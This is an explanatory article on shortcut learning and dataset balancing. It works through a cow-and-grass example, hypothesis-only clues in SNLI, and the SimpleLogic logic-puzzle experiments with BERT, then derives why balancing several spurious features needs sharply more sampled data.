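# Why removing several spurious features from training data at once becomes exponentially costly

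## Spurious features, shortcuts and balanced datasets

Dataset balancing is a way to keep a machine-learning model from learning the wrong rule. For example, a model can be trained to recognize cows from photographs labeled "cow" or "no cow". If most of the cows stand on grass, the model may learn to detect grass instead, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. The builders of the dataset can try to prevent this by changing the mix of photographs until exactly half of those with grass show a cow and grass no longer helps predict the label.

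Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, argued that this remedy soon requires too much data. Removing one misleading feature from the training data can help a model generalise, but removing several jointly takes far more examples. They calculated that the number needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. Together, more features predict the answer more accurately, so examples that go against the pattern become rarer. The researchers based their argument on logic puzzles generated by a program.

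### Labels, features and shortcuts

The label is the answer a model should predict for an example. Often there are only two labels, such as "cow" and "no cow". A feature is any property of the input, such as a patch of green, a word, or the length of a sentence. A feature correlates with the label when knowing the feature changes the odds of the label. Models learn from these correlations, and many are useful. Horns, for example, help a model recognize cows.

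A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it. Which features should decide the label depends on the task, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes explicit. In its running example, a model has to sort pictures of birds into land birds and water birds. The background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird by its own characteristics, but if the aim were to sort by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

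Some of these correlations come from the world (water birds do spend more time near water) and others from the way someone collected the data, as when only the water-bird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Definitions of "spurious" vary. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) count every correlation between a single word and a label in language-understanding tasks as spurious.

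A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, a rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on test data that differ from them systematically. Its example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted shape.

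Researchers call the first kind of test data i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") and the second kind out-of-distribution. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test parts produces i.i.d. test data. The split carries the spurious correlation into the test set, where the shortcut works as well as it did in training. A high score on i.i.d. data therefore cannot show which rule the model has learned. Using a larger dataset does not help much, because even very large datasets usually still contain many openings for shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

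### One hundred photographs

An invented dataset of 100 photographs, with two labels and one two-valued feature, is enough to define the quantities that the cost of balancing depends on.

| Background | Cow | No cow | Total | Share with a cow | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No grass | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each row is a cell, the set of all examples that share one value of the feature. The conditional label probability is the share of a cell's examples that have a given label. For cows on grass, Pr(cow | grass) = 45/50 = 0.90, where the bar means "given". The probability is skewed when it is far from one half. The minority share is the share of a cell's examples that have its rarer label. On grass that label is "no cow", at 5/50 = 0.10; away from grass it is "cow", at 10/50 = 0.20.

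The shortcut "answer 'cow' whenever there is grass, and 'no cow' otherwise" gets 45 + 40 = 85 of the 100 photographs right, and it would get about 85% right on new photographs from the same source. If someone edited the backgrounds so that every photograph with grass lost it and every photograph without grass gained it, the same rule would score 15%. A model that recognised cows would score the same before and after the change.

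The grass rule and a perfect cow detector give the same answer on 85 of the original photographs. Only the other 15 (five with grass and no cow, ten with a cow and no grass) provide evidence against the grass rule.

### Balancing the table

Balancing means changing the dataset until the feature no longer predicts the label. In this table, each cell has to end up half "cow" and half "no cow". There are three common ways to do this.

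The simplest way to balance the dataset is to drop examples at random from the larger side of each cell. This removes 40 of the 45 photographs of cows on grass and 30 of the 40 photographs with neither cows nor grass. Of the original 100 photographs, 10 on grass and 20 off it remain. Dropping the others also unintentionally reduces the share of photographs with grass from half to a third. Restoring it to half means dropping ten more photographs without grass, which leaves 20 in total. Zhang and colleagues apply this stricter standard to their own data. They require each value of the feature to stay as frequent as it was, which they call preserving the dataset's coverage.

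Adding examples avoids the waste. The builders keep all 100 photographs and find 40 more of grass without a cow and 30 more of cows away from grass, for a total of 170. But these are the photographs that were scarce to begin with. If the source still yields five photographs of grass without a cow in every hundred, finding 40 of them means looking through about 800. Sometimes builders can seek out the missing examples directly. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how the makers of VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, did this by adding, for each question and image in the earlier version, a second image to which the same question has a different answer.

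Reweighting keeps the same 100 photographs and changes how much each one counts in training. Each of the five photographs of grass without a cow gets a weight of 5, each of the ten cows off grass gets 2.5, each of the 45 cows on grass gets 5/9, and each of the 40 remaining photographs gets 5/8. All four groups then have a total weight of 25, and photographs with grass still make up half of the total. This method discards no photographs and requires no new ones, but the five photographs of grass without a cow now account for a quarter of the total weight.

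| Method | Grass, cow | Grass, no cow | No grass, cow | No grass, no cow | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Dropping | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Dropping, grass kept at half | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Adding | 45 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 170 |
| Reweighting (weights) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Concentrating weight on a few examples in this way can cause overfitting, where a model that sees the same examples repeatedly, or with a large weight on each, memorises them and learns nothing general from them. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared drawing rare examples more often with giving them a larger weight, which are equivalent on average. They balanced the labels rather than the cells, but the danger is similar. On two of their datasets, accuracy on the worst-served group collapsed over long training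 runs under both methods, which they attributed to overfitting. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, saw a milder version on an artificial problem with one genuine and one spurious feature. Dropping examples and reweighting them both led the model to the genuine feature, but reweighting did so only when they stopped training at the right moment.

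Reweighting makes the dataset look balanced, but it adds no rare examples, so the evidence against the grass rule is still the same 15 photographs.

### "Cat" and "sleeping" in a language dataset

The best-known case from language data is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has some 550,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide what the first sentence, the premise, implies about the second, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it cannot be, and neutral if it might be. To build the dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a Flickr photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

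Models can often pick the right label in natural language inference from the hypothesis alone, even though the task should require reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% with a neural network that also never saw the premise.

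Single words are part of the explanation. Poliak and colleagues divided the number of times a word occurs with a given label by its total number of occurrences, which gives the conditional label probability of the cell "hypotheses with this word". The probability of contradiction was 0.88 for "sleeping", which occurs 108 times, and 0.84 for "cat", which occurs 49 times. With three labels, an uninformative word would have a probability near one third.

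Neither word contradicts anything by itself. Workers who had to write false sentences quickly could say that a person was asleep, since someone asleep is not doing whatever the caption describes. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that "cat" appears because many of the photographs show dogs.

Dropping examples to balance the labels removes a larger share of the data here than in the cow table. A probability of 0.88 means that about 95 of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" belong to contradictions, which leaves 13 for the other two labels together. Balancing all three labels for this one word would therefore keep at most six occurrences of each, or 18 of the 108.

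Crudely deleting examples can also create the opposite bias. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. They thought it better to balance such clues across the labels than to try to eliminate them.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the full models, which did see the premise, also used these clues. They split the test set into pairs that their premise-blind classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. Three strong models of the day scored 92 to 93% on the first group and 69 to 73% on the second. Some of that gap may reflect pairs that are harder for other reasons, but it is large and in the direction one would expect if the models relied on the hypothesis.

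MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, has the same problem. Idrissi and colleagues counted 14,671 training pairs in which the hypothesis contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", and 76% of them are contradictions.

Current language models still benefit from such clues, though they no longer depend on them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on new sentence pairs that could not have been in their training data. Some pairs followed the style of MultiNLI and others avoided its best-known clues. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs, against 37 to 57% on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the pairs without the clues. On intact pairs without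 the clues, all eight models scored between 93 and 98%.

### From one feature to several

Balancing a single feature can make a large difference. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six fairly small language models on two tasks. One task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a remark at the end of the text giving someone's opinion of the solution. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. In the training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The researchers reversed this correlation at test time.

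They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The maths graders scored 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the fine-tuning method, and the occupation classifiers scored 0.27 to 0.38. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the models relied on the shortcut and it gave them the wrong answer. Training on data in which the shortcut was balanced raised the scores to between 0.69 and 0.79 for maths and about 0.94 for occupation.

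Real inputs have more than one spurious feature. Suppose some of the 100 photographs also show a fence, and fences also tend to appear with cows. One can balance grass and fences separately, so that neither predicts the label on its own. Balancing them jointly is harder, because each of the four combinations (grass with a fence, grass without one, and so on) has to be half "cow" and half "no cow". The five photographs of grass without a cow are now split between two of these combinations, and perhaps none of them shows a fence.

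Zhang and colleagues use the term "statistical feature" for any statistic of an example that correlates strongly with its label, such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle. They also count combinations of such statistics as features.

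## Removing one feature from a set of logic puzzles

Researchers had trained language models on randomly generated logic puzzles, found that the models solved nearly all new puzzles from the same generator, and concluded that the models had learned to reason. A high score on i.i.d. data cannot settle whether a model has learned to reason, so Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two different ways, trained a model on one set and tested it on the other. When the model did badly, they balanced one feature of the training puzzles to see whether that would help.

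### Puzzles about Alice

They called their collection of puzzles SimpleLogic. Every puzzle is about someone named Alice and consists of facts, rules and a query. The label is "true" if the facts and rules prove the query and "false" if they do not. Here is a small example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rule 1: If kind and tired, then calm.
- Rule 2: If calm, then brave.
- Rule 3: If brave and kind, then proud.
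- Rule 4: If shy, then proud.
- Rule 5: If proud and shy, then bold.
- Query: Is Alice proud?

A procedure called forward chaining solves any such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the first round, rule 1 shows that Alice is calm. In the second, rule 2 shows that she is brave, and in the third, rule 3 shows that she is proud. The label is therefore "true". Rules 4 and 5 never apply, because nothing establishes that Alice is shy. For the query "Is Alice bold?", the label would be "false".

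The depth of a provable query is the number of steps in its shallowest proof, which is three here. For an unprovable query, the depth is how far back you have to trace the possible proofs before they all fail. SimpleLogic includes queries with depths from 0 to 6.

The adjectives, which logicians call predicates, come from a list of 150. Their ordinary meanings don't matter. For example, a rule in one published sample puzzle leads from "perfect" to "lonely". A puzzle has 5 to 30 predicates, at least one fact, and at most four times as many rules as predicates. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and no rule contains "not". Without this restriction the puzzles could be very hard, because no known method is fast on every problem in full propositional logic.

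The puzzles were designed to leave a model with nothing to learn except the reasoning. The sentences follow a fixed template, so the model does not have to handle varied wording, and no puzzle requires outside knowledge. There are roughly 10^360 possible puzzles, far too many to memorise.

### A version of BERT that solves every puzzle

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from the other positions. BERT-base, the standard small version, has 12 layers.

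Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT's size and structure would not explain a failure on the puzzles. For a BERT model with n layers, some setting of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solves every SimpleLogic puzzle requiring at most n − 2 steps. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the proof covers puzzles of up to ten steps, and the puzzles used need no more than six.

The proof constructs parameters that make the network carry out forward chaining. The first layer parses the text, each middle layer performs one round of reasoning, and the last layer outputs the answer to the query.

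The first layer stores each rule as a vector with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot contains a truth value and a signature that identifies the predicate. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the empty slots. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

Each middle layer then does two things:

1. Attention matches every condition with the conclusions that have the same signature, giving preference to those already proved. The condition receives a value of at least 0.8 if its predicate is proved and at most 0.2 if it is not.
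2. The rest of the layer adds the three values to get a sum s, and computes 10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)], where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The result becomes the truth value of the rule's conclusion.

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the formula gives 0. The layer has then applied every available rule once, and the next layer can use the new conclusions.

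The researchers also programmed this construction, and it solved all the puzzles up to depth 10. But the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist. The experiment tested whether training on examples would find them.

### Two ways of generating puzzles

Choosing uniformly among all possible puzzles would have produced a poor dataset. Over 99.99% of the puzzles would have had exactly 30 predicates and 120 rules, the maximum size, because there are far more possible puzzles of that size than of all smaller sizes. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote two sampling programs, one that chooses the rules first and one that chooses the answers first.

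Rule-Priority picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules uniformly at random from the allowed values, then generates the facts, rules and query at random. It computes the label last, by forward chaining.

Label-Priority sets the answers before it generates the rules. It sorts the predicates into levels, randomly sets each one to true or false, and makes the true predicates on the lowest level the facts. For each predicate on a higher level, it adds a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same truth value as the conclusion. This gives every true predicate a chain of rules leading back to the facts. Finally, it adds random rules as distractors, but rejects any that would derive a false predicate from true ones.

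Either program can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, according to the researchers, but some puzzles are much more likely under one program than the other. The correct way to solve a puzzle doesn't depend on which program produced it, so a model that had learned forward chaining, or anything equivalent to it, would score equally well on both sets.

With each program they generated 80,000 puzzles per depth, or 560,000 in total, and split them into training, validation and test sets. The version they published in 2023 at IJCAI, a major AI conference, gives half these numbers (40,000 and 280,000) but the same accuracies.

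### Near-perfect scores that did not transfer

The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that BERT answered correctly at each depth. "Modified Label-Priority" is a third set, made by changing the Label-Priority program slightly so that queries tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
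| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

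When the training and test puzzles came from the same program, BERT was right at least 95% of the time at every depth. The model trained on Rule-Priority also did well on shallow Label-Priority puzzles, but its accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6. The model trained on Label-Priority did worse on Rule-Priority puzzles, where its accuracy was already down to 53.0% at depth 2.

The second model seems to recover at greater depths, but this is probably an effect of the test set. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) uses the same data and reports that deeper puzzles are more often unprovable. For Rule-Priority, the share of unprovable queries rises from about 20% at depth 0 to 76% at depth 6. Always answering "false" would therefore score about 76% at depth 6, better than the model's 69.2%.

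Training BERT on both sets did not teach it a procedure that worked reliably after a small change to one of them. The model did very well on new puzzles from the same mixture, but its accuracy on the modified Label-Priority set dropped to 80.3% at depth 3 and about 55% at depths 5 and 6.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason, and they found no evidence that adding more kinds of puzzles would eventually work. The first conclusion follows from the scores, at least for deeper puzzles. The second is based on a single mixture and a single model size. Vompa and Tammet (2026) have since reported, in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, that much deeper networks transferred from Rule-Priority to Label-Priority almost perfectly.

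### Why more rules make a query easier to prove

If BERT was not reasoning, it must have used some other property of the puzzles to predict the labels so accurately, possibly the number of rules. In the Rule-Priority set, 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules are provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore do better than chance just by counting the rules.

This pattern follows from monotonicity, the property of logic that adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. In the example above, the proof that Alice is proud would remain valid whatever rules were added. But a new rule can make more statements provable. With the rule "If calm, then shy", the facts would also prove that Alice is shy, and therefore bold.

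If a program adds one random rule to each of a thousand puzzles, all the provable queries stay provable and some of the others may become provable, so the share with the label "true" cannot fall. The same holds for each further rule. The correlation between the number of rules and the label "true" therefore arises from the task itself, unlike the one that crowd workers introduced by mistake when they wrote about sleeping people in SNLI.

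The argument is exact only when everything else about the puzzles stays fixed. In the actual datasets, puzzles with many rules also differ in other ways; for example, a puzzle with 80 rules must have at least 20 predicates. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected the share of provable queries to rise only roughly with the number of rules, and they confirmed that it does so in Rule-Priority, in Label-Priority and under uniform sampling. They believed the same would happen in any dataset not deliberately constructed to avoid it.

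The curve has a somewhat different shape in each of the three cases, and the paper uses this difference to explain why BERT's accuracy did not transfer. If guesses based on the number of rules are well calibrated for one set, they will be off for another.

This can be only part of the explanation, because guessing that the query is provable when there are many rules helps in both sets. Vompa and Tammet generated their own puzzles with the two programs and measured how strongly various features correlate with the label, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of rules had a correlation of 0.28 in Rule-Priority and 0.42 in Label-Priority, but the number of times the query's adjective appears in the puzzle had a correlation of 0.43 in Rule-Priority and −0.07 in Label-Priority. A model that learned to rely on the adjective count in Rule-Priority would get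 almost no benefit from it in Label-Priority. Vompa and Tammet selected their puzzles somewhat differently, so the figures may not match the 2022 data exactly, but differences this large probably exist there too.

Changing the logic can make the labels easier to control. *RobustLR* (2022), another test of logical reasoning, adapted the Label-Priority program and added negation, so that a statement can be true, false or unknown. This made it possible to set the mix of true and false statements in each puzzle. For the "unknown" label, *RobustLR* still had to generate extra puzzles and discard those with a skewed mix.

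### Balancing the number of rules

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether BERT was using the number of rules. They made a balanced version of the Rule-Priority set by generating about ten times as many puzzles and discarding most of them, so that about half the puzzles with any given number of rules were provable. They did this only for puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the set. The balanced set had the same size and mix of rule counts as the original, so a difference in the results could not be due to a smaller dataset or a shortage of long puzzles.

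| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | Label-Priority | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 93.1 | 81.3 | 68.1 |
| Rule-Priority | Balanced | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
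| Balanced | Rule-Priority | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.0 |

Balancing improved the transfer to Label-Priority. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6, by 6.3 percentage points at depth 5, and by 2.7 points at depth 4, but fell by 0.2 points at depths 0 and 1. The shallow puzzles left almost no room for improvement. The benefit was more even as a share of errors, with balancing removing about 40% of them at depth 3 and 25% to 30% at depths 4 to 6.

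The original model also did worse on the balanced puzzles than on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles, with accuracy at depth 6 falling from 95.5% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues argued that only the model's reliance on the number of rules could explain this drop, since the balanced puzzles were selected from the same source.

The evidence favours the researchers' explanation, but the shortcut's effect is smaller than the original model's 7.2-point drop suggests. Balancing keeps a larger share of the unusual puzzles, such as those that have 80 rules and still do not prove the query, and these may be harder for other reasons. The model trained on balanced data had little opportunity to learn the shortcut, yet it also did worse on the balanced puzzles, scoring 94.4% at depth 6 compared with 97.0% on the ordinary ones. If that 2.6-point drop reflects harder puzzles, it leaves about 4.6 of the original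 model's 7.2 points for the shortcut to explain.

The balanced model remained far from solving the puzzles in general. A model trained on Label-Priority scored 99.0% on that set at depth 6, 41.7 points more than the model trained on unbalanced Rule-Priority data. Balancing the number of rules closed about a quarter of this gap. The rest of the gap may exist because the model relied on other features or because it learned a partly correct procedure that breaks down on long proofs, but the accuracies alone don't show which.

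### The replication and a second model

Enström and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with the same settings and random seeds. They did not expect identical numbers, because hardware differences can change training results. The table compares the two studies at depth 6.

| Trained on | Tested on | Zhang and colleagues | Enström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 95.9 |
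| Rule-Priority | Balanced | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| Balanced | Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Balanced | Label-Priority | 68.1 | 57.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 69.2 | 69.9 |

The main findings held up. BERT again did much worse on puzzles from the other program, and balancing again raised accuracy on Label-Priority, from 50.0% to 57.2% at depth 6. Across all depths, the average rose from 84.7% to 87.5%. The original study's figures imply a similar rise, from about 88% to 91%. In both studies, balancing raised accuracy at every depth from 2 upwards and lowered it slightly at depths 0 and 1. The drop on the balanced puzzles was also nearly the same in both studies.

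The exact size of the gain is less certain. Two models trained in the same way on balanced data differed by 10.9 points on Label-Priority at depth 6, about as much as the 10.8 points gained by balancing in the original study. Some other results differed more. At depth 1, the model trained on Label-Priority scored 66.9% on Rule-Priority in the original study and 92.5% in the replication. Neither study reports how much accuracy varies over repeated training runs, so the consistent direction of the effect is better evidence than its size.

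The 2022 version of the paper tested only BERT. For the published version, Zhang and colleagues added experiments with T5, a language model that generates text instead of choosing between labels. T5 also scored nearly perfectly on puzzles from its training program and failed on the others, and it too generalised better after they balanced the number of rules. The result is not peculiar to BERT, although both models are transformers of the same generation. The training method also matters. When Enström and colleagues trained a model to produce proofs one step at a time, with a separate program keeping track of what it had proved, it transferred almost perfectly even without balancing. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) still uses SimpleLogic for such comparisons.

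The number of rules was convenient to balance because it is easy to count and predicts the label for a clear reason, but it was probably not the most informative feature. In Vompa and Tammet's Rule-Priority puzzles, the number of rules whose conclusion is the query had a correlation of 0.49 with the label, compared with 0.28 for the total number of rules. Zhang and colleagues identified two more statistical features, the number of facts and a measure of how many conditions the rules have, and left both in the balanced training data.

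## How many examples it takes to balance a feature

To balance a single feature, Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million puzzles and kept 560,000, or one in ten. A short calculation gives a similar ratio, which depends on how skewed the labels are in the worst cell.

### Balance, coverage and size

The researchers set three requirements for the new dataset:

1. Balance: in every cell, half of the examples have each label.
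2. Coverage: each value of the feature stays as frequent as it was.
3. Size: the dataset ends up as large as it was.

Dropping the surplus examples of the more common label in each cell is an easy way to balance a feature, but it discards most of a cell where the labels are very uneven. The paper gives figures for two cells of the Rule-Priority set. The puzzles with 38 rules are almost balanced already, so 6,822 of the 6,860 remain. Of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% are provable and only about 170 are not, so 339 remain.

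Before this step, puzzles with 38 rules were three times as common as puzzles with 80 rules. Afterward, they were twenty times as common, so the training data would contain very few long puzzles. The researchers had rejected uniform sampling for a similar reason.

Restoring the original proportions requires shrinking the other cells too, because the 80-rule cell has no unprovable puzzles left to add. It kept about 15% of its puzzles, so every other cell can keep only about 15%. The last column of the table applies that percentage to the 38-rule cell.

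| Rules | Original puzzles | Provable | Surplus dropped | Coverage restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 6,860 | 49.9% | 6,822 | 1,002 |
| 80 | 2,322 | 92.7% | 339 | 339 |

Balancing discards more than 5,800 puzzles with 38 rules, although there was almost nothing wrong with their labels. The remaining dataset is much too small to meet the size requirement, so the researchers had to start with a much larger sample.

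### The oversampling factor

The oversampling factor k is the number of examples the builders must sample for each example in the finished dataset, so a finished dataset of n examples requires sampling kn. Suppose one cell has frequency q and minority share m.

- To preserve coverage, the cell must fill qn places in the finished dataset.
- To achieve balance, half of those places, qn/2, must go to the rarer label.
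- On average, kqn of the sampled examples fall in the cell, and kqmn of these have the rarer label.

The sample therefore contains enough of the rarer label only if

kqmn ≥ qn/2, which simplifies to k ≥ 1/(2m).

The more common label always has enough examples, because it makes up at least half of the cell. The condition has to hold in every cell, so the cell with the smallest share of the less common label determines k for the whole dataset.

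The frequency q cancels out, so even a cell that contains one example in a thousand can force the builders to sample fifty times as much data as they need if only 1% of its examples have the rarer label.

| Minority share m | Commoner label | k | Sample needed for 560,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 1.7 | 0.93 million |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5 | 2.8 million |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50 | 28 million |
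| 0.001 | 99.9% | 500 | 280 million |

Balancing a mildly skewed feature takes few extra examples, but the number rises steeply once the feature almost determines the label. If the feature matches the label 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, it predicts the label only slightly better, but balancing it takes ten times as many examples.

An estimate of k has to use the share of whichever label is rarer in a cell. Zhang and colleagues write that one can estimate k from the smallest share of provable puzzles in any cell, but in cells with many rules, unprovable puzzles are rarer. This rule matches their own numbers. For a cell that combines two features and has 97.5% provable puzzles, they give k = 20.0, which is 1/(2 × 0.025).

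### What the balanced puzzles cost

At 80 rules the minority share is 0.073, so the formula gives k = 6.8. The researchers used a factor of 10, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. A factor of 10 would correspond to a minority share of 0.05, so either some cell with fewer than 80 rules is more skewed than the 80-rule cell, or the researchers allowed a margin.

The share of puzzles the researchers would keep depends on the number of rules and the label. If the larger sample has the same proportions as the original set, it contains about 23,200 puzzles with 80 rules, of which some 1,700 are unprovable. The finished set needs 1,161 puzzles of each label with 80 rules, so the researchers would keep about two thirds of the unprovable ones and one in nineteen of the provable ones. At 38 rules, they would keep about a tenth of each.

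For puzzles with up to 110 rules, they estimated that k would exceed 100, which implies a minority share below 0.005, or fewer than one unprovable puzzle in 200. Generating the roughly 56 million puzzles needed would have taken 200 hours on the same processor, and removing the feature completely would have taken even longer.

These figures all fit the 2022 dataset size of 560,000, which is probably the right one for this calculation. With the smaller size in the 2023 version by Zhang and colleagues, 5.6 million would be 20 times the dataset size, not the stated 10.

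They stopped at 80 rules because 90% of the puzzles have no more than that. Going up to 110 would have taken ten times the work to balance at most another 10% of the puzzles. This was feasible, since generating puzzles is easy to split between machines. But training BERT took less than two days on four graphics cards, so generating the data would have become by far the longest part of the experiment.

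The tenth that they left alone still has skewed labels. If the share of provable puzzles stays above 92.7% beyond 80 rules, as the trend suggests, a guesser could answer "true" for those puzzles, toss a coin for the rest, and be right 54% to 55% of the time. So the number of rules was still slightly informative in the balanced set.

Balancing also works only for the exact quantity that the builders measure. The puzzle sets contain equal numbers of puzzles at each depth, but the depth of an unprovable query depends on whether the search runs backwards from the query or forwards from the facts. Researchers usually equalise the backward depth. Vompa and Tammet found that this leaves the forward depth heavily skewed towards small values in Rule-Priority puzzles, and that a model can use this skew as another shortcut for predicting whether the query is provable.

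### A cheaper formula when coverage may change

Balancing takes fewer examples if the builders let some feature values become rarer. The formula for this case follows from the definitions above, though Zhang and colleagues do not give it.

Each cell can now keep all its examples of the rarer label and an equal number of the others. If the rarer label makes up a share m of the cell, the cell keeps a share 2m of its examples. A cell with frequency q therefore contributes 2qm to the share of the dataset that remains, which is twice the sum of qm over all cells.

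This sum is also an error rate. Someone who sees only the feature does best by always guessing the commoner label in the cell, and is then wrong for a share m of its examples. The sum of qm is therefore the lowest error rate, e, that anyone can achieve by guessing the label from the feature. Statisticians call it the Bayes error. The oversampling factor becomes

k = 1/(2e).

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* that one can calculate e by taking the smaller of the two labels' probabilities at each value of the feature and adding these up. For the 100 photographs of cows and grass, this gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Then k = 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3, so balancing leaves 30 photographs. With coverage preserved, the worst cell has a minority share of 0.10, so k = 5 and 20 photographs remain. Both results match the earlier count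 by hand.

When the two labels are equally common, 2e equals what Bhattacharyya and colleagues call the statistical similarity between the feature's distribution among examples with one label and its distribution among examples with the other. The similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no value in common. If the similarity is one tenth, the builders need ten times the data.

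The error rate e is an average of the minority shares, weighted by cell size, whereas the formula with coverage uses the smallest share. Allowing coverage to change therefore never increases k, and sometimes reduces it greatly. Suppose 99% of a dataset lies in cells with a minority share of 0.3, and the other 1% lies in a single cell with a minority share of 0.001. Then k is 500 if coverage must be preserved and about 1.7 if it can change.

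This takes fewer examples because it nearly deletes the difficult cell, which shrinks from one example in 100 to about one in 30,000. A model trained on this data would have almost no difficult examples to learn from. For the logic puzzles, those would be the puzzles with many rules.

### Cutting every group to the size of the smallest

Researchers who work with image and text datasets often use a simpler procedure. They group the data by label and feature value, so that cows on grass, for example, form one group. Then they randomly remove examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, and train on what is left. This balances the data and makes every feature value equally frequent, whatever its frequency was before.

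With two labels and a two-valued feature, the procedure keeps four times as many examples as the smallest group contains. This is often a small part of the data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues kept 3.4% of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is whether the person has blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. They kept 4.6% of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

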